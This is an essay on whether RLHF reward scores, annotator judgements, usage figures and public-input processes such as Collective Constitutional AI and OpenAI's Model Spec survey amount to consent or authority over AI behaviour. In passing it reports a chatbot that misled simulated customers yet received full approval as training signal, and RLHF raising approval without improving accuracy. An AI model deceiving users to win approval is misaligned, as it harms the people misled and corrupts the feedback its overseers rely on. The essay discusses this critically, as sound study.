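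The rules of consent are most developed in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to a particular act by someone else, under a particular description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touching for some other purpose. If a competent adult refuses a substantial intervention, their earlier agreement does not make it permissible, no matter how often they gave it.

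The philosopher A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), sets out five conditions for binding consent:

1. The person knows the crucial facts, and nobody has misled them.
2. They intend to give consent, and so to change what others may do.
3. They are competent to decide, which may rule out someone who is very young or drunk.
4. They act voluntarily, without coercion, exploitation or undue influence.
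5. The content is acceptable. In most legal systems, for example, nobody can bind themselves to become a slave.

Simmons also finds personal consent far more convincing than majority consent. A majority seems to have authority over someone only if that person first agreed to let the majority govern them.

### How a reward score measures up

A reward score is a model's prediction, so it is not an act by any person. It is based on annotators' choices, and in some recent systems, such as Apertus 1.5, a model made those choices too.

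Annotators consent to do the work and to let the developer use the results, but their consent covers only their own labour and data. It can't cover a stranger who later asks the model about a job offer, because that person never gave the annotators the right to decide for them.

Annotators also judge only the answers, not what the developer does with their choices. An annotator who picks a careful answer over a blunt one has compared two texts. The developer uses that choice to change how a model responds to millions of other prompts, in settings the annotator may know nothing about. The annotator meant to complete a task and probably wasn't thinking about releasing anyone from a duty.

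Comparisons also give annotators no way to reject every response. Suppose all five annotators thought a language model should not give career advice at all. They could still make the same 15 choices among A, B and the padded answer C, and the reward model would learn the same scores. No particular score marks where a response becomes acceptable. A thumbs-up on a single response is closer to consent, but approving a text doesn't give anyone permission to deploy a model.

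A reward score also differs from consent because it pools annotators' preferences. All of B's losses come from the two annotators who rank it last, but the reward model offsets them against the other three annotators' votes and gives B a score well above C's. By contrast, if three patients agree to an operation, their agreement does not permit the same operation on two others who refuse.

Withdrawing is also difficult. If an annotator changes their mind after training, the model's weights stay the same. The developer could delete that person's comparisons and retrain the model, but most datasets don't record who made each choice.

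Finally, deception can raise a reward score even though it undermines consent. When Liang and colleagues' chatbot misled simulated customers about televisions, the customers' approval still counted in full as a training signal. That approval would have failed Simmons's first condition if it had been treated as consent to a purchase.

### Why a perfect prediction would still fall short

A developer could fix some of these problems with a personalised reward model that perfectly predicted whether a particular person would say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar case in medicine, where future patients may refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they will be glad to have had. Current practice would still honour the refusal.

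Whether a perfect predictor should replace consent depends on why consent matters. One common justification is that patients are usually the best judges of their own good, so letting them decide protects them. If that were the only reason, a perfect predictor would make consent unnecessary.

Other justifications for requiring consent do not weaken as predictions improve. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives, and forcing one on them is wrong for reasons that have little to do with their health. The reason may be that people are entitled to govern their own lives, or that nobody should be under another person's arbitrary control. The encyclopedia finds difficulties with each of these justifications as a complete account, so the requirement of consent is better supported than any single explanation of it. But under most of these justifications, predicting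 that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement.

The medical standard doesn't transfer directly to language models, though, because it applies to substantial interventions in a person's body or private sphere, and reading a chatbot's answer is rarely one. A developer does not wrong a user simply by choosing a default tone without asking. Consent matters more when a model acts on someone's behalf, uses their private information or helps to decide what happens to them.

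### Preference, welfare, consent and authority

Four ideas are easy to run together when a developer describes a model as "aligned with human preferences".

| Idea | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which option a person ranks higher | Someone likes the blunt answer better than the careful one |
| Welfare | How well a person's life goes | They take the job and are happier, or they regret it |
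| Consent | What a person permits others to do | They let an assistant send the acceptance letter |
| Authority | Who has a right to decide for others, giving them a reason to comply even if they disagree | A legislature decides whether employers may use a model to choose whom to hire |

Someone can prefer blunt advice from an assistant and still not want the assistant to act on it. People also consent to things they don't prefer, such as letting a relative stay when they would rather not.

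Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that "preference" can mean what a person wants for their own welfare, what they think best after weighing everything, including morality, or simply what they chose when asked. Annotators usually express the last kind. They judge how well a response meets a criterion, such as following instructions, which may have little to do with their own lives.

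In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is reasonable evidence about users' enjoyment but leaves out the copyright holders' claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the holders might have a veto, which no number of happy users could override. A veto works much more like consent than a weighted average of preferences does.

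In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that respecting shared preferences can conflict with even a small amount of individual liberty. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, one prudish and one lewd. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man's first choice is for the prude to read it, and his second is to read it himself.

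If each man decides about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Sen's *liberal paradox* is that no rule can respect both unanimous preferences and each person's say over one private matter for every possible set of preferences.

A reward model trained on the two men's comparisons would give its highest score to the outcome in which the prude reads a book he has a right to refuse. "The prude reads it" wins three of its four comparisons, "nobody reads it" wins two, and "the lewd man reads it" wins one. The prude could agree to read it, perhaps to keep it from the other man, and that would remove the objection, but a high score is not a substitute for his agreement.

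### Three roles for annotators

If annotators' choices are not consent from the people affected, developers need another reason why those choices should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise *authority*, which means that their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the decision is correct.

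Each role requires a different way of collecting data. The table has two rows for evidence because evidence about facts has different requirements from evidence about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
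| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither check is suitable | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither check is suitable | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

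Coyne puts InstructGPT under "extension" because it was meant to follow its researchers' preferences, and Anthropic's 2022 assistant mainly under "evidence" because its crowdworkers had more freedom to judge for themselves. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning belongs under "authority" because it concerns whose judgements should decide a case.

A single project may need all three. Coyne would leave a model's tone largely to its designers, treat a medication dose as a matter of evidence, and give a representative group authority over whether the model takes a stance on a political controversy. But some combinations are contradictory. For example, a developer can't claim that its annotators decide independently if it removes them for disagreeing with it.

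He warns that a developer may advertise one role while using another. A developer that says the public or a group of experts made a decision, but keeps control of the result, appears to have handed over responsibility that it still holds. Calling a high reward score "what people want" can have this effect, especially when the people were contractors the developer selected for agreeing with its staff.

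#### Could a representative panel have authority?

Coyne doubts that a single annotator has any authority just from doing the job. He thinks a panel could have some if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. He draws on philosophers who argue that political representatives should be chosen by lot. Most people would resist being governed by one randomly chosen stranger but would find a representative group easier to accept.

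One might object that the panel isn't independent, because the developer writes the questions, pays the panel and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can give power over themselves to bodies they create, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. The developer would have to stay out of the process once it was running.

This argument shows that annotation could carry some authority. Few existing datasets meet the argument's conditions, and the authority it supports is mainly over the developer. If the panel decides that a model should decline to take sides on an election, the developer has a reason to train it that way. Whether people outside the panel also have a reason to accept the result depends partly on whether the panel represents them. A panel that represents American adults has a weak claim to decide for users in Kenya.

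The training method could also override a panel's decision. Suppose the five annotators were a representative panel that decided by majority rule. The panel would choose B by three votes to two, but RLHF and DPO would favour A. A developer that wanted to respect the panel's authority would need the panel to agree to the aggregation rule as well as vote.

Even if a panel had authority, that would not mean people had consented to it. Coyne acknowledges that only the designers have agreed to it. Its authority would be like that of a jury, whose verdict can bind a defendant who never accepted the jurors.

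### "People would have agreed"

A defender of reward scores might accept that nobody has consented, but argue that people *would* consent if asked, and that a good reward model shows this.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection in the 1970s, in response to John Rawls's theory of justice. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed on Monday.

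Simmons's encyclopedia entry distinguishes three versions of hypothetical consent. The first is based on what fully rational people would accept, the second on what real people could or would have accepted if pressed, and the third on what they would have accepted if they had been able to respond, as when a surgeon treats an unconscious accident victim. Simmons regards only the third as a genuine appeal to consent. The other two are arguments that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whether or not anyone consents.

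The third version can sometimes justify what an AI system does. Suppose an assistant notices what looks like fraud on a bank account while the owner is asleep, and has to block a payment at once. The best available guide is a prediction of what the owner would want. But the prediction has to be about that particular owner, and most of the time the developer can ask people what they want.

Hypothetical agreement also has a more modest use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that stakeholders have negotiated, with different standards for different uses. Real negotiation is slow and leaves gaps, so they suggest filling some of these with the norms people would have agreed on. This is a reasonable way to look for fair rules. But in their account, fairness may require a justification that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, and a reward score doesn't test for that.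 B can score well even though two people in five rank it last, and the score doesn't show whether their objection is reasonable.

### Consent through use

People may also show acceptance by using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. The argument is that people who dislike how the models behave can stop using them.

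Philosophers know this argument from debates about government. Locke held that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its laws. In 1748 David Hume answered that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying when his only alternative is to leap into the sea.

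Simmons accepts that silence or inaction can express consent, but only when it is a significant choice, made in a clear situation and without coercion. In an example from his 1979 book *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the chair of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks whether anyone objects. The members' silence counts as agreement because they know what is being asked, when to speak up, and that objecting would do them little harm.

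Nobody asks a person who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet whether they accept the model's defaults, and closing the window does not register an objection. Some people also have limited freedom to stop. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same period, and some of those workers were probably following an employer's instructions.

Surveys suggest that use is a poor guide to approval. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share with that opinion at 63% in February, against 2% who said it was advancing too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the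 Associated Press and NORC with a similar result: 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. If 62% of adults use AI at least occasionally and 64% think it is developing too fast, at least a quarter must be in both groups. (The figures come from different surveys almost a year apart, so this is only a rough minimum.)

These polls make it hard to treat people's use of a chatbot as acceptance of whatever developers are building. They do not show that people reject any particular model, because a person can like a chatbot's answers and still worry about the pace of development.

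The argument from tacit consent is more convincing for a narrower claim. Someone who knows how a model tends to answer, could easily switch to another and keeps using it has plausibly accepted those kinds of answers. That acceptance covers only their own use of the version they know. It doesn't extend to an update that changes the model's behaviour, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, and it isn't consent from a job applicant whose CV they ask the model to assess.

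### Authority that rests on serving people well

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority that does not require consent. He argued that someone normally has authority over a person if that person would do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a pharmacist's instructions about a dose deserve to be followed because a patient who follows them will usually do better than one who works out the dose alone.

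A developer could similarly argue that people have good reason to follow its model's advice if it is better than their own judgment, whether or not they agreed to how the model was trained. This is probably right in some areas. A model that reliably recommends correct drug doses could have authority in Raz's sense over a user with no medical training, though perhaps not over a specialist.

To establish this authority, however, the developer would need evidence, independent of the reward score, that following the model leads to better decisions. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised people's approval of answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Raz also excludes matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, which may include whether to take a job. And even if a model deserves trust about doses, its developer does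 not thereby gain a right to decide how careful or blunt everyone's advice should be.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that serving people well is not enough when some people use AI to exercise power over others. Such power raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and people's collective control over their shared lives. Great benefits might outweigh these objections but do not remove them. He therefore requires that power serve justified ends (the "what"), follow proper procedures (the "how") and be held by people with the authority to use it (the "who").

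Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps needed access to a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google controlled. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing by health authorities. Lazar thinks that even if the companies balanced privacy and public health correctly, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

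A reward score is at most evidence about whether a model's behaviour is good. It doesn't show whether people can challenge a decision, or whether the developer was the right body to make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws a similar distinction between whether a system pursues good objectives and "by what right" someone sets them. Social media platforms gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, yet many users questioned why a few companies should make the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that the public *recognises* power as rightful. People can accept power that isn't rightful or reject power that is, so their recognition is evidence about whether power is rightful but does not settle the question.

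Raz and Lazar disagree about whether good service can be enough, and the answer may depend on the case. Raz's account fits an adult who asks for help with a technical problem and can check the result. Lazar's further demands are more convincing when a model shapes the terms on which many people live together. He suggests that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

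### The developer's freedom to design a product

A developer can say that the model is its product and that nobody has a right to a different one. Similarly, newspapers choose a house style without asking every reader, and novelists don't need permission for their endings. Coyne gives this argument some weight. He would let designers decide most questions of style, because companies have an interest in their reputation and perhaps in free expression.

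This reply succeeds for many of a model's traits. Consent releases people from duties, and a developer has no general duty to make its model careful, blunt or cheerful. A developer that prefers response B to response A may train the model to give B, provided it does not mislead users about what they are getting. It would have the same right if it had never hired an annotator, so a high reward score adds nothing to that right.

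Other people's rights limit the freedom to design a product. A carmaker can choose the shape of a car, but not how much risk it may impose on pedestrians. Similarly, controlling a model doesn't entitle its developer to control a stranger's private information or set the terms on which employers judge applicants. Users' enthusiasm for the model doesn't change this, because users can't waive other people's rights.

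### Coercion instead of authority

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that discussions of AI and authority often address the wrong problem, and that the more pressing concern is *coercive power*, the ability to restrict what people are free to do. They define authority as involving commands or claims that give people reasons to act, and a language model that refuses a request makes no such claim. For example, an assistant that won't buy meat because of its developer's rules isn't telling the user to become a vegetarian.

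Steingrüber and Baum are responding partly to Gabriel and Keeling, who worry that aligning AI with one moral scheme could unjustly impose values on people or even dominate them. They reply that coercion depends on the alternatives. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, a user who can easily buy it through another assistant or in a shop is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. If that assistant became the only practical way to shop, its developer could be coercing users through the same refusal. Keeping several differently aligned systems available could therefore prevent much of the problem without a vote on how each should behave.

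This is a good answer for users with real alternatives, and it explains why a refusal by one chatbot among many usually matters little. But a choice of products does not guarantee real alternatives, because developers often distil models from the same teachers or score them with the same judges, so their defaults may be similar. Steingrüber and Baum themselves call for safeguards against systems that are aligned too uniformly.

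Switching also helps only people who can switch, and a job applicant cannot choose which model an employer uses to screen CVs. Power can work without blocking options. Lazar includes the ability to shape what people believe and want, and points out that a tiny influence on each voter could decide an election in an evenly divided country. A model that always gives blunt advice may likewise change what many users do, even though each of them is free to ignore it.

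Steingrüber and Baum also object to Schuster and Kilov's claim that RLHF, constitutional AI and the crowdsourcing of moral judgements all fail as democratic procedures. They reply that these are technical tools for putting values into a model, and that people can first choose the values democratically or leave the choice to experts. The distinction is useful, but the two steps are not fully separate, because the choice of tool partly determines the values. The five annotators' opinions lead to A under RLHF and mostly to B under supervised fine-tuning.

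When a model's behaviour is coercive, someone has to justify it. Giving everyone affected a say could be a justification, but Steingrüber and Baum identify two difficulties. First, someone must set the rules of the vote or discussion before it begins, and people who reasonably reject those rules may also reject the result. Second, if the process accepts only what everyone can agree on, it may produce principles too thin to guide a model. Someone then has to add to them, and those additions need justification too.

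## Procedures that give people affected a say

Both difficulties turn up in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked members of the public how their models should behave, and each time staff chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Five tests help in judging how much such an exercise is worth:

1. Representation: do the participants resemble the people affected?
2. Information: do they know enough about the options and their consequences?
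3. Binding force: does the developer have to follow the result?
4. Means of objection: can someone challenge a rule and get an answer?
5. Ability to withdraw: can a person take back their agreement or opt out?

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public input into technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The aim was to write a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional AI, from the public's suggestions instead of the company's.

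For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom models also affect.

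Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and suggestions they considered irrelevant, which left 275. One proposal, that the AI should report illegal activity, was dropped because the model had no way to do so, a reason that would not apply to a model that can send email.

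To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. A statement's score is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

score(s) = Π P(agree with s | group g), taken over all groups g.

If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among the statements they kept was 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group if both agree at the same rate.

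Suppose one opinion group is the two annotators who like careful advice and the other is the three who want a straight answer. "Always weigh both sides" and "always give a clear recommendation" would each be supported by one group and rejected by the other, so both would score close to zero. "Avoid padding" would score 1. The constitution would then include the principle against padding, and the model applying the principles would choose between careful and blunt answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they selected each principle separately and left the model to decide how to resolve conflicts between them.

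The researchers also merged similar statements. Training draws on the principles at random, so an idea that several people had submitted would otherwise have carried more weight. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

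The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
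|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Helpfulness, by human raters | 6 Elo points | 8 Elo points |
| Harmlessness, by human raters | 0 Elo points | 22 Elo points |

The difference in helpfulness was too small to be statistically significant. The difference in harmlessness was only just significant, and a gap of 22 Elo points means that raters would choose the second model about 53% of the time. (The paper's own table labels this measure "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

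Some answers differed more than one would expect from the scores. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On survey questions about politics, the public model seems to have declined to answer more often, and its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less. Both tendencies fit a constitution that stresses objectivity. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so the experiment shows that the public's text changed the model, but not that the model did what the public asked.

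### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the *Model Spec*, first published in 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people and OpenAI's wish for much broader public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the larger attempt to gather public input that followed in August.

About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each, gave reasons and wrote their own criteria. Ranking specific responses avoids a weakness of the Anthropic exercise, since people who agree that an AI should be objective may still disagree about which of four answers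 is objective.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI accepts that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If a company's rules ranked the three job offer responses B, A, C, the five annotators would agree with the rules on 73% of comparisons. The three who like blunt advice would agree on every comparison, and the other two on only a third.

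Researchers turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes, some by hand and some with an automated system, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces the outcome:

| Subject | What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them |
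| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

The first change clarified a rule that already allowed general political persuasion. OpenAI did not adopt the two requests for greater freedom. It had a fair reason for rejecting tailored political content, because participants judged single responses and had no reason to consider what millions of such messages might do to an election.

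Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced later in 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica. OpenAI delayed the feature in early March 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely, after staff and investors expressed concern. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects first. It may well have been right to be cautious, but investors apparently had an influence over the decision that the survey's participants lacked.

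It is also unclear what the survey changed in any model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so a new rule in it can affect a model. The August 2025 report measured people's agreement with the Spec but did not test a model's behaviour before and after the changes. OpenAI didn't go back to participants to ask whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

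### Rules that companies write themselves

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company said its models do not yet fully reflect the document. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within whatever room is left. The company publishes a log of changes and invites comments.

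In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the chain of command essentially unchanged from the previous version. Instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override many of the rules below that level, and even implicit signs of what a user wants can override the weakest ones.

The new version of the Spec would handle the five annotators' disagreement quite well, because each could get the kind of advice they like. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that the form of an answer should suit the person who asked. In one of the Spec's examples, about job offers, the model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. The Spec allows less tailoring on factual and political subjects. A user who once said "I'm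 a committed Democrat" should still get balanced coverage of a court decision unless they ask for something else.

Anthropic also writes its own constitution. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes it as the top-level guide for Claude's training and behaviour, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Spec's emphasis on rules. The earlier version that Huang and colleagues used for comparison drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments adopted that declaration, so it has a public standing that a company's own ideas lack, but Anthropic chose which parts to use and how to turn them into instructions for a model.

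| Test | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Company documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | US adults who already knew of generative AI | English readers in 19 countries | Company staff, with public comment on the Spec |
| Information | General rules, short instructions | Concrete answers, but no wider effects or trade-offs | Staff know most about the models; publication lets outsiders read the rules |
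| Binding force | No stated commitment to use the result in products | Advisory; internal review decides | The company can rewrite its own rules |
| Means of objection | Vote against a rule or propose another | Give reasons and criteria | Comments on the Spec; users can override its lower-level rules |
| Ability to withdraw | No procedure described | No procedure described | Users can change their own instructions or stop using the model |

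The company documents do better on the last two tests than one might expect, at least for users. Neither public exercise let participants appeal when staff discarded their proposals. The documents do worst on representation. Nothing in the table offers much to people affected by someone else's use of a model.

### What public input can and cannot supply

Anthropic's participants came close to being the kind of group, representative of at least American adults, that Coyne thinks could have authority over a developer. But neither company agreed to be bound by the result, so both exercises are better described as ways of gathering evidence about what people think, and OpenAI was open about treating its results that way. The evidence is useful, but a company that acts on it is still making its own decision.

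Abiri doubts that better company procedures would be enough. Meta set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. He argues that such a board can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having that power over public speech. He wants institutions that the public already recognises to help set the most important rules, with reasons that ordinary people can follow and an impartial review for those who object. For example, a legislature could set binding limits on what a company's constitution may contain and leave the rest to the company.

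A binding vote would still not be consent. A principle could enter the public constitution even if about 15% of each opinion group did not agree with it, and people outside the sample had no vote.

Individual permission has to come from the individual, usually at the time. In an example from the Model Spec, a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai, and the model finds a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. It should ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or disclose it without asking. The Spec also says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A user who has told the model not to let them order sweets can cancel that instruction later. This rule keeps permission revocable, though Mowshowitz would like people to be able to bind themselves more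 firmly.

These safeguards cover only what users let a model do for them, but public rules are most needed when a request affects someone else.

### Objections to public participation

Cost is not a serious obstacle to surveys of this size. Paying 1,002 people for an hour at $15.50, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid their raters, would cost about $15,500. Staff time is harder to find. OpenAI noted that its manual method of drafting proposals would not scale to many more participants. The automated method would scale, but it missed some nuances. In one conversation, only the researcher working by hand inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI also worried that a process with many automated parts might lack legitimacy because people would find it hard to interpret.

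**Lack of knowledge** is a stronger objection. One reply is based on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be more reliable than their members. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could get the same benefit by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for asking the public, that nobody is sure what the right values are.

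A better reply is that people often know more than experts about how a rule would affect their own lives. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto particular ones. How much say the public keeps would then depend on how often the experts used the veto and whether they had to explain themselves.

**Group-aware consensus** is meant to stop majorities from overruling minorities. Suppose all 900 people in one opinion group support a rule, but only 30 of the 100 people in another do. The rule has 93% support overall but a group-aware score of 0.30, so it would have failed in Anthropic's exercise. But this protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each group opposed a rule because it harmed people with a particular disability, and everyone else supported it, the score would be 0.81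 and the rule would pass.

Blocking a rule also has a drawback, because the model still has to do something when no rule applies. Coyne notes that majority decisions are easier to accept when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win another. This does little for a group that loses every time, so a developer would need to check whether the same people keep losing. OpenAI left disagreement among its participants to future research.

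**Representing people worldwide** is the hardest problem for a company with users in most countries. Huang and colleagues say their constitution reflects the views of American adults and might not suit other populations. OpenAI's survey covered more countries, but outside the United States it averaged fewer than 40 participants per country, too few to represent any of those countries well.

Larger samples would help, but they would not settle how to combine people's views. Counting every person equally would give the most populous countries the most influence, while counting every country equally would give a citizen of a small country far more influence than a citizen of India. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, argue that powerful AI should follow "the will of humanity", but take no firm position on how to aggregate it. They suggest that a system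 that affects only some people should be accountable to those people. OpenAI has similarly raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different value systems. Separate defaults would work for the tone of career advice, but a country's own defaults could not by themselves justify what a model does to people in other countries.
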